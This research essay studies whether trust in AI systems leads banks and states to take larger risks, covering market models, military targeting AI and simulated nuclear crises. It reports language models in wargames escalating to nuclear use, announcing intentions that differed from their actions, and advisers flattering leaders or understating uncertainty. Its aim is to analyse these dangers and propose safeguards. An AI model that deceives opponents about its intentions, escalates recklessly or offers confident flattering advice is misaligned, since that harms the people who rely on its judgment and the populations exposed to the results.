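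The evidence that banks used models as a pretext is strongest where a bank already needed a lower risk estimate. JPMorgan's investment office had already breached its risk limit when it switched to the new model, although it may also have believed that the old one was too strict. The banks that reported low risk when they were short of capital are another example. Better forecasts would not have helped much in these cases, because the banks had a reason to avoid using them.

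Models probably had more influence on which risks banks took than on how much they borrowed in total. Even without the formulas, many investors and lenders would have been optimistic in 2005, but they would have been much less likely to put so much money into the securities whose dangers the formulas missed.

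## AI in financial markets: trust, shared models and faster crises

Banks and funds have begun to give AI systems some of the work that their staff and risk models used to do. Finance could therefore be the first place where firms trust AI because it has worked well in ordinary conditions and then get into trouble in a crisis, as they did with earlier risk models. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has given the most detailed account of how this might happen, although he thinks AI is broadly good for the financial system.

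### Trusted with more until a crisis comes

Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that AI systems gain trust by doing well at simple tasks that suit them. A bank might first use one to sort customer complaints, then to approve small loans, and eventually to set the collateral it demands from hedge funds. Good results at each stage seem to justify the next. Danielsson compares this to the Peter principle, the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. By then the bank may depend on the system, because it no longer employs the junior staff who would have learned to do the work.

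Banks often promise that a human will always make the important decisions. Danielsson doubts these promises, since a bank that keeps people involved will be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't. Regulators may face the same pressure. Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann predicted in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) that AI would spread "by stealth" even among authorities that prefer caution. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human to check everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic, as Seers reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

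In a crisis, the bank would then rely on the system for decisions that the system has had little data to learn from. Danielsson estimates that a crisis happens about once every 43 years, and nearly all market data come from ordinary days. Each crisis also differs from earlier ones in its details. How bad it gets depends partly on what the central bank does, but central banks deliberately keep their plans vague, and past data can't reveal a decision that officials haven't yet made.

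Danielsson calls this wrong-way risk. Bankers use the term for an exposure that grows as the danger grows, like UBS's reliance on insurers that were most likely to fail when it needed them. With AI, the system is least reliable when the decision matters most. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) gives an example close to the licensing effect. If an AI system sets collateral requirements too low, it encourages risky positions and makes them riskier, because funds can borrow more against the same capital.

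The argument is strongest for systems that learn only from market data. A language model is also trained on histories of past crises and can reason about how a new one might unfold. Many human traders have been through only one or two crises themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann don't test the important comparison, which is between AI and the people it would replace.

### Can AI see trouble coming?

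Some evidence suggests that AI can be useful in a crisis. Gilson (2026), in *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis*, describes a model that the economists Antonio Coppola and Christopher Clayton trained on 14 years of data about investors' holdings, ending in 2019. The model accurately predicted how investors traded during the crash of 2020, at the start of the COVID pandemic. Its training data would have included the 2008 crisis, but the pandemic was a very different shock, so AI can apparently apply some of what it learns to a new kind of crisis.

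But predicting who will sell during a crash is easier than predicting the crash, and neither prediction shows what would stop it. Coppola and Clayton therefore recommend combining such models with economic theory about the effects of policy.

Their model could also encourage the risks it was meant to detect. If banks expect regulators to step in after a warning from the model, they may buy more of the vulnerable assets. Other investors may move their risks to parts of the market that the model doesn't cover. Firms could therefore take more risk because they trust a regulator's AI system, even if they don't use one themselves.

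### Run or stay

In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, each trader, human or AI, responds to a shock by either staying or running, which means selling assets or withdrawing money. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches the system's strength, θ, which is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.4, for example, a crisis occurs when at least 40% of traders run.

A trader who runs earns nothing. A trader who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing a position, and earns b if there is no crisis. If b is 2 and c is 1, staying gains 1 without a crisis and loses 1 in a crisis. The best choice therefore depends on what everyone else does.

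In the model's solution, a trader who is exactly undecided considers every possible share of runners equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, and the expected gain from staying is bθ − c. This is zero when

θ* = c/b,

which is 0.5 in the example. Traders run if they think the system is weaker than this threshold and stay if they think it is stronger.

AI gives traders more accurate estimates of the system's strength. When estimates are rough and the true strength is near 0.5, some traders run and others stay. When estimates are very accurate, nearly everyone stays if the strength is 0.51 and nearly everyone runs if it is 0.49. The threshold is still 0.5, so crises are no more likely, but they are more sudden and more traders run.

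Speed does move the threshold. The figure of 0.5 assumes that everyone who tries to get out succeeds. Suppose that people succeed only with probability p, because some are too slow, while AI systems always succeed. If AI systems make up a share μ of traders, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 if all the traders are human, 0.4 if half are AI and 0.5 if all are AI. A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive only in the first case. Faster traders take more money out before anyone can react, which gives everyone else more reason to run.

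Shared information makes the outcome harder to predict. If traders rely mostly on one public signal, the same conditions can lead to either calm or a run, because each trader does what they expect the others to do.

AI steadies the market when a shock is mild and the financial system is strong. AI traders recognize that a crisis is unlikely, keep their assets and may buy what nervous people are selling. But when AI traders predict a crisis, they make the fall in prices worse. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so each tries to sell before the others. Danielsson thinks a crisis that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

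That estimate is plausible but doesn't come from the model, which has no measure of time and represents speed only as a better chance of getting out. The model also takes the strength of the system as given and leaves out how much firms borrowed before the shock, so it can't show whether trust in AI leads them to borrow more.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make markets calmer from day to day but make extreme falls worse. If they are right, AI trading could increase borrowing even at banks that don't trust AI. Smaller daily price moves would lower the value-at-risk that banks' older risk models calculate, which would loosen their limits and let them borrow more.

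### Many firms, one mistake

When investors disagree, some buy while others sell, which keeps prices steadier. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that AI will reduce this disagreement. Only the largest banks can afford to build their own systems, and smaller ones will buy from a few AI companies. Banks also buy much of their market data from the same suppliers, such as Bloomberg and S&P. Long-Term Capital Management's imitators had to learn about its trades to copy them, but firms with similar AI systems could arrive at the same trades independently.

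Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, represent the problem with a simple formula for an AI system's error:

error = ρ × (shared error) + √(1 − ρ²) × (the system's own error).

Suppose 100 funds estimate the value of a share, each with a typical error of $10. If their errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the average estimate is off by about $1. If each fund's error instead has a correlation of 0.6 with a shared error (ρ = 0.6), the average is off by about $6, and adding more funds hardly reduces it. The correlation between any two funds' errors is then only 0.36, so their systems could seem fairly different and still push the price in the same wrong direction.

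Breeden has warned of the same danger. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she was more worried about many agents reacting identically to the same signal than about agents behaving irrationally.

### The estimate that AI makes tail losses 18% to 54% larger

Meng and Chen try to quantify this danger. In their model, AI systems with the same error sell together and push the price down. The lower price then does real damage, for example by raising the company's borrowing costs. The systems learn from the new data, become more pessimistic and sell again.

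If each dollar of loss causes another r dollars of loss, and those cause more in turn, the total is 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so an initial loss of $100 grows to between $118 and $154. They calculate r as

r = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is the similarity of their errors, β is how strongly prices affect real values, and λ′ is how far an order moves the price.

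The data come from the quarterly reports that large investment managers file with US regulators, covering 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, the average similarity between managers rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 in the following six years. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Similarity also jumped by about a third during the COVID crisis.

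The estimate of 18% to 54% comes from the model, and nobody has observed AI causing losses of that size. The inputs are also uncertain. Meng and Chen infer that 70% of investors use AI partly from the growing similarity of portfolios, which is what AI is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that their value for β, 0.28, also reflects ordinary learning by investors. With ρ at 0.6, the formula's numerator is only about 0.12, so λ′ must lie between about 0.34 and 0.78 to produce their range for r. If λ′ were 1, losses would be only 13% larger.

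The formula has a more basic problem. In the model, AI trading lowers λ′, which means that orders move the price less. This normally makes a market safer, and such a market is usually considered deeper, but Meng and Chen describe the change as a loss of market depth. Because the formula divides r by λ′, a lower λ′ also makes the feedback stronger. Their claim that risk accelerates as more investors adopt AI depends on this step.

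The rise in similarity also began years before investors could use today's language models, and index funds or the growth of a few giant technology companies could have caused some of it. Meng and Chen control for both and still find a link with AI, but they call their causal evidence suggestive.

The study's most relevant finding is that market stress hardly changed how much returns differed among managers that mentioned AI in their filings, but increased the differences among other managers by about 40%. This is what one would expect if AI users make similar mistakes in good times and bad, though the data cover few stressful periods.

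### What AI traders do in experiments

Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), found in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that AI systems followed the crowd less than finance professionals did. They repeated, with four language models, an earlier experiment in which 32 professionals traded an asset. Each trader received a private hint about the asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models based their decisions on their own hint 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hint and reacted to other traders in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the trend.

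This counts against the idea that AI traders will chase each other into bubbles. But it is weak evidence about shared errors, because systems can make the same mistake without copying each other. Hansen and Lee make this distinction too. In one variation, they used red for good news and green for bad news, and the models made very few rational decisions. A habit that many models learned from human writing could mislead many firms at once.

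Other experiments have produced bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) set up markets in which 20 AI traders could buy and sell a share. The share paid an average of 0.7 per period while cash earned 5%, which made it worth 14, and the traders had all the information they needed to work this out. On average across 14 language models, the price still rose well above the share's value before falling back. The traders expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do.

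Individual models differed widely from the average. Markets run by GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 typically mispriced the share by more than 10, while those run by DeepSeek V3 or Llama 3.3, a newer version of Llama 3.1, priced it almost perfectly. Mixing two models sometimes reduced the bubble, but some mixed markets did about as badly as the more bubble-prone model alone. These results make it risky to generalize from any one model, especially since the models in both studies are now well behind the best available.

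There is also some evidence that AI traders behave more alike than human traders do. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran market experiments with language models in which each trader's decisions affected the price the others faced. The models reproduced some features of human markets but varied less in their behavior than people do.

None of this shows what happens in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, found no study that had measured herding among AI agents in live trading. It also cites an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings they were shown, which suggests that the amount of herding depends on the information they receive. The traders in Ouyang and Sui's experiment could not borrow, so it can't show whether AI systems would take on more debt after a long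 calm period.

### Are firms borrowing more because they trust AI?

Financial firms still seem to be near the start of the path Danielsson describes. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said that they first adopted current AI tools in compliance, call centers and back-office work (Cook (2026), in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*). She expected the next generation to spread further into work with clients and markets. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, had found firms using AI agents for fraud detection and customer service. Starting with simple tasks fits Danielsson's account, but cautious firms would also start there.

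Breeden told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system as a whole, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank of England is working with other countries on simulations to find out when AI traders would act alike. But regulators may be slow to notice a change. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board said that authorities were at an early stage in tracking AI's risks and had significant gaps in their understanding, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025).

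The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) described retail investors pouring money into leveraged products tied to AI companies. Cook noted that technology companies were borrowing more to build data centers. But these investors and companies are betting that AI will be profitable, which they could do without asking an AI system to assess the risk.

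None of these studies or official reports identifies a firm that borrowed more because it trusted an AI system's estimate of risk. The experiments didn't test whether this happens, and figures for total borrowing can't show why firms borrowed. A better test would compare positions within one firm, some with limits set by an AI system and others with limits set by older methods, much as the German study compared loans within the same bank.

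## Would AI delegates lead states to take similar risks?

Armed forces already rely on AI in war, but mostly to find and choose targets, which is very different from managing a crisis with a rival. Nobody has yet observed leaders working with an AI delegate through many crises, so the evidence has to come from today's military systems, wargames and experiments, and from comparing each part of the financial precedent with rivalry between states.

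### What armed forces use AI for

The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, which US forces run on Palantir software. It combines data from drones, satellites and other sources, picks out possible targets and presents them to commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The paper also describes Israeli systems that recommend targets in Gaza and Ukrainian systems that combine battlefield data.

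Maven played a large part in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Within a month the total had reached 13,000. By July the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for military victory. If he is right, the software did its job quickly, but leaders wrongly took its output as evidence that they had won the war. A bank makes a similar mistake when it uses value-at-risk (VaR) as a guide to the worst possible loss.

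On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have told several news outlets that US forces were involved, and have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Maven's role remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, thinks a person made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

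*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg report, adds staffing cuts and a weakened civilian-protection office to the list of causes. The reason for those cuts matters to the comparison with finance, but the published accounts don't settle it. If the Pentagon cut staff because it expected Maven to do their work, trust in Maven removed a check on Maven. If it cut them for other reasons, commanders may have relied on Maven because they had too few people left.

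Earlier uses of Maven also give little reason to think it makes targeting safer for civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined US operations in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. He also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. A survivor said the men were farm workers going home, which the US military rejected. If the survivor's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

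These systems help people decide what to strike. A delegate would have to judge how a rival will react to a threat, whether to offer a concession and when to stop. Success at helping to choose targets is weak evidence of ability to make those judgments, just as a bank learns little about a crisis from a system that sorts complaints well.

### A president and a chatbot

One reported episode comes closer to what a delegate would do. In December 2025, President Trump asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their leader, Nicolás Maduro. Grok predicted that many would welcome it. Trump ordered the operation in January, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said the episode left him thinking Grok was ingenious. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) and *Time revela que Trump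 consultó a la IA Grok* (La Verdad, 2026) both take the story from a report in *Time* magazine. Tomazin adds that the quick success in Venezuela emboldened Trump to attack Iran, but gives no source for this.

The order of events fits a licensing effect. But the account relies on anonymous officials, and it does not show that Trump would have called off the operation if Grok had predicted riots. US forces were already attacking Venezuelan boats when he asked, so he may have been close to a decision. And if success in Venezuela made him bolder, it could have done so without any AI.

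Armed forces use Grok as well. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration acknowledged, in a lawsuit over Musk's data center, that it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran. A leader who trusts a chatbot's political forecasts may therefore also command forces that depend on the same company's system.

### Turning a balance sheet into a rivalry

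In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue that opposing military AI systems could escalate a conflict by reacting to one another faster than commanders could follow. They compare this to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 9% in about five minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. The comparison works well for speed, but it leaves out borrowing and the calm years in which firms build up their risks. Extending it to include these requires a counterpart in state rivalry for each part of the financial process.

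| In finance | In a rivalry between states | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Commitments beyond what a state's forces can meet, higher alert levels, or less time to check a warning | No balance sheet gives the ratio, and a firm commitment may prevent the challenge |
| A low risk estimate | A delegate's assurance that a rival will back down | No formula turns the assurance into a larger limit |
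| A margin call | A challenge that a state must answer at once | A state can sometimes stall or give up part of what a rival wants |
| Lenders | Allies, legislatures and staffs who could object | Few of them can cut a leader off as quickly as a bank can |

Commitments resemble borrowing because they bring benefits immediately and require little until someone tests them. Suppose a state has the forces to fight one war at a time but has promised to defend three allies, each with a 2% chance of being attacked in any year. If the attacks are independent, two or more will happen in the same year about once in 850 years. But if a first attack creates an even chance that a second rival will attack while the state's forces are busy, the state will face two wars at once about every 34 years. A delegate that had studied only quiet decades would have little basis for choosing between these figures,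 just as the rating agencies had little basis for the correlations they used.

However, a promise to defend an ally can make an attack less likely, while borrowing doesn't make a bank's assets safer. Adding commitments can therefore reduce a state's risk, provided its rivals believe them. The closest match to a bank's leverage is a promise that leaders lack the forces to keep but make anyway because a delegate assures them nobody will test it.

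Warning time is a second kind of margin. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming US nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a country that fully trusted an AI warning system might employ fewer such officers or leave them out of the decision. This would save time and money in ordinary years, as a bank saves money by holding less capital, but it would remove the margin that absorbed the error in 1983. Developers would also have to train the system largely on simulated attacks, because there are so few real ones.

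Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe a state's version of a margin call, in which an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania. Commanders have minutes to respond and no time to verify the warning, so they might rely entirely on the system's advice. Like Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998, a state in this position could not wait. A rival may be more dangerous than a lender, though, because it may want the state to fail, while most lenders only want their money back.

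The counterpart to lenders is the weakest of the four. LTCM's banks could have demanded more collateral at any time, and their own money was at stake. An ally that depends on a state for protection cannot easily threaten it, and a legislature may learn of a decision only afterwards. In July 2026, US lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). They were still checking, but more than four months after the strike they lacked the information to do it properly.

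Staff may be the most important check, because they see a decision before the leader makes it. Schneider argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that authoritarian leaders, who often distrust their officers, may replace some of them with loyal AI agents. She expects the agents to tell these leaders what they want to hear. A delegate that is loyal in the sense used here would not deliberately flatter the leader, but replacing officers with it would still remove people who might have noticed its mistakes.

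### Safer confrontations, but more of them

Suppose a state enters one serious confrontation a decade, with a 2% chance that it ends in a disaster such as a major war. An AI delegate then cuts the chance to 0.5% by reading the rival more accurately. Leaders see that confrontations have become safer and enter five a decade. If each confrontation has a chance p of disaster and there are n of them, the chance of at least one disaster is

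1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Confrontations per decade | Chance of disaster in each | Chance of disaster per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a delegate | 2% | 2.0% |
| 5, with a delegate | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 5, with a delegate | 1% | 4.9% |
| 2, with a delegate | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2, with a delegate | 1% | 2.0% |

With five confrontations, the risk per decade rises from 2% to about 2.5%, even though each one is a quarter as risky. If the delegate misjudges some rare kind of crisis and the true risk per confrontation is 1%, the risk per decade is 4.9%. Leaders would think they had added half a percentage point of risk when they had added almost three. Over 50 years, the chance of a disaster would be 22%, compared with about 10% if they had never used the delegate.

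States would be unlikely to discover the mistake from experience. Five confrontations in a row would all end safely 97.5% of the time if the risk in each were 0.5%, and 95.1% of the time if it were 1%. By the rule of three, states would need about 300 confrontations, all ending safely, to rule out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

But the example assumes that leaders respond very strongly to the lower risk. If the delegate's figure is right, the risk per decade rises only if they enter more than four times as many confrontations as before. Banks responded less strongly. At the rate Adrian and Shin found for investment banks, cutting measured risk to a quarter would not quite double leverage. Leaders who responded like those banks would enter about two confrontations a decade, and the delegate would cut the risk per decade in half. Even if the true figure were 1%, the risk per decade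 would be no higher than without the delegate.

Leaders might respond more strongly than banks because a state needs no funding to make a threat and loses little if the rival backs down. But a state has a limited number of disputes, and most leaders don't want as many confrontations as they can safely have. They could instead use their new confidence to take a harder line in each confrontation, which would raise the chance that each one ends in disaster and offset some of the safety the delegate added.

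An increase in risk is not always a mistake, either. Leaders may gain something valuable from the extra confrontations and consider 2.5% an acceptable risk. But people in other countries would suffer from a war without sharing in those gains, much as a bank's lenders bear the losses that exceed its capital.

### How people handle uncertain tools

Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run games that come closer to testing whether trust leads to larger risks. Her players were on the brink of nuclear conflict, with no clear way to de-escalate or win. The organizers gave them a new cyber weapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command and communications, and told them that the extent and duration of its effects were uncertain. Players tended to ignore this uncertainty. Their overconfidence in the weapon made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely,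 and the tendency was strongest among players who knew little about nuclear strategy.

This is some of the best evidence that overrating a technology can lead people to take extreme risks. But the players trusted a weapon, not an adviser with a long record of good advice. They were also desperate for a way out, and Schneider notes that people tend to overestimate a technology when it supports something they already want to do. Some players may have used the weapon as a pretext, as some banks seem to have done with their models.

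Kahn and colleagues studied trust in advice more directly. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, the cadets received advice that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier. The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public did. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to the public.

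Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, since people should rely more on a system that has passed its tests. That is a reasonable general habit, but in the experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets gave it more weight because of its reputation, as LTCM's lenders did with the fund. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people over-rely more often on automation that is consistently very accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. Leaders could therefore be least likely to catch the failures of a delegate that rarely failed.

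Distrust can also be dangerous, because a leader who overrules a good delegate could cause a disaster that the delegate would have prevented. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

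In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline, and the other nine had none.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score that the models couldn't see, with 450 for the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and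 the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed off only 25% of the time after a model threatened or used nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

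GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in games without one, well below nuclear use, and 900 in games with one. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was too cautious.

Other models made that mistake during the games. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay with conventional forces on the next. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In another, Claude was well ahead with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Both forecasts failed much as a VaR figure does after a calm year, because they relied on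 the opponent's past behavior when its circumstances had changed.

These results call for caution because the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. In the scenarios, some players were also told that they might never have such an opportunity again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may play differently.

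It is also hard to say whether people would have done better. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports that systematic comparisons of models and people in realistic simulations are scarce.

Payne's games suggest what a delegate might recommend in a crisis, but even a perfect simulation of this kind couldn't show whether a leader who had received good advice for ten years would start more crises. The models acted as leaders, and no human principal received their advice or decided how far to trust it.

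### Reasons to expect more caution from leaders than from banks

A trader who loses a bank's money usually keeps past bonuses, while a leader who starts a disastrous war can lose office, freedom or life. Leaders also get no yearly bonus for threats that happened to work. Voters can punish them too. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the Iran war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November 2026 midterm elections, but those defeats came months after the decision to attack. Personal danger can also encourage gambling, because a leader who expects to lose power anyway has little left to lose, like the owners of a bank with almost no capital.

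The lack of a formula linking risk estimates to action is a better reason to doubt the comparison. In the German loan data, a lower risk estimate led to more lending because a rule let the bank hold less capital. No rule lets a state make twice as many threats when a delegate halves its estimate of the danger. A leader would have to decide each time, and could refuse. The mechanism with the best evidence in finance is therefore missing between states, although governments could recreate it by tying alert levels or launch procedures to an AI system's estimates.

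Unlike a VaR figure, a delegate could also tell the leader that it has seen few crises like this one and might be wrong. It's doubtful that this would help much. Schneider's players knew that their weapon's effects were uncertain and used it anyway. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and in the same turn chose to threaten a strategic nuclear attack. Schneider adds that many AI agents understate their uncertainty because their developers design them to inspire confidence.

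Leaders ignore human warnings too. Raw Story's *Trump's ignored warnings, beaming applause and private fuming exposed* (2026) reports that Trump disregarded explicit warnings before attacking Iran, and that the gloomy predictions then came true. This counts against relying on an AI delegate's stated doubts to restrain a leader. It also weakens the argument that a delegate's reassurance would be dangerous, because a leader willing to go to war against advice doesn't need that reassurance.

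*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives further reasons for caution. Armed forces test their systems strictly, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have good reason not to commit to a machine's decision. Several governments have also pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The paper also argues that a state's willingness to take dangerous risks with AI will depend mainly on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state confident of surviving a first strike can wait and check a warning, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal has a reason to automate.

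If that is right, the states with the least margin for error would rely on AI in the most dangerous ways. Similarly, in the bank data, banks that were short of capital reported the lowest risks. AI could also leave more states with little margin for error, because better surveillance would make their mobile missiles and submarines easier to find.

### Reasons to expect worse from a failure

Banks at least have a long record of daily prices to learn from, whereas an AI delegate would have few serious confrontations between major powers and no nuclear wars between them.

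A rival would also look for the delegate's weak points. Nobody intends most market losses, although some traders did push prices against LTCM once they expected it to fail. If a delegate handles 99 of 100 equally likely kinds of crisis well and always fails in the other, it fails 1% of the time. If a rival discovers the weakness and manages to create that kind of crisis just one time in ten, the failure rate rises to about 11%. A good record against rivals who hadn't yet found the weakness would not reveal this risk.

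If both governments bought their AI systems from the same company, the rival could search its own copy for weaknesses without provoking real crises. The two systems might also share the same errors. Schneider expects enemies in wartime to manipulate AI models, their training data and the people who use them.

States also have no lender of last resort, whereas public authorities could step in for LTCM and AIG. In a war, allies can send weapons and mediators can carry messages, but nobody has the authority or the resources to rescue two nuclear powers from each other. Brown, Gould and Hamilton's own comparison has the same problem, because a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone but no central authority can stop both sides in a war.

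The lack of a rescuer and the severity of the losses are reasons to fear failure more, but they don't show that leaders would take more risks. A leader who knows that nobody will come to the rescue might be more careful. Some LTCM investors and bank shareholders lost everything, but other people could study what had gone wrong, change the rules and start again. A nuclear war could kill millions of people before anyone learned that a delegate had underestimated the risk, and the surviving governments might be unable to use the lesson.

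## Which financial safeguards could carry over to AI delegates

After 2008, regulators introduced bank rules to limit the damage when a risk model is wrong. Governments could copy some of these rules for AI delegates before one fails. A useful safeguard has to work even when the delegate is wrong but confident and persuasive.

### A limit that ignores the risk estimate

The simplest of the new rules is the leverage ratio, which requires a bank's capital to be at least a set share of its total assets, however safe those assets seem. A 4% minimum, for example, lets a bank hold assets worth up to 25 times its capital. The Basel Committee introduced the ratio in 2010 alongside the existing rules, which tie capital to estimated risk. Many banks had built up excessive leverage while their risk-based capital looked strong, according to the Financial Stability Institute's overview, *Basel III leverage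 ratio framework* (2017). The ratio also covers commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet, such as promised loans.

The bank in the earlier example had 5 of capital and a limit based on value-at-risk (VaR). It could hold 100 of assets, and then 200 after a calm period halved its measured risk. A 4% minimum leverage ratio would have capped its assets at 125. A 3% fall in asset values would then have cost it 3.75 instead of 6, and it would have survived because the loss was smaller than its capital.

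The ratio gives less protection against a single bad position. UBS held about $50 billion of super senior mortgage tranches and wrote down $21.7 billion on them, but a 3% ratio would have required only $1.5 billion of capital against them. The ratio might have helped by making the tranches unprofitable. If shareholders want a 10% return, $1.5 billion of capital costs $150 million a year, or 0.3% of the position. One banker, giving an illustrative figure, put the yearly payment investors would want for taking on such a tranche's risk at only 0.1%.

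The Basel minimum leverage ratio is 3%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Leverage ratio requirements for global systemically important banks* requires the largest international banks to exceed this by half of the risk-based capital surcharge they face because of their importance to the financial system. A bank with a 2% surcharge therefore needs a leverage ratio of 4%. *Calibrating the leverage ratio* (2015), a study in the Bank for International Settlements' quarterly review, found considerable room to raise the minimum to between 4% and 5%.

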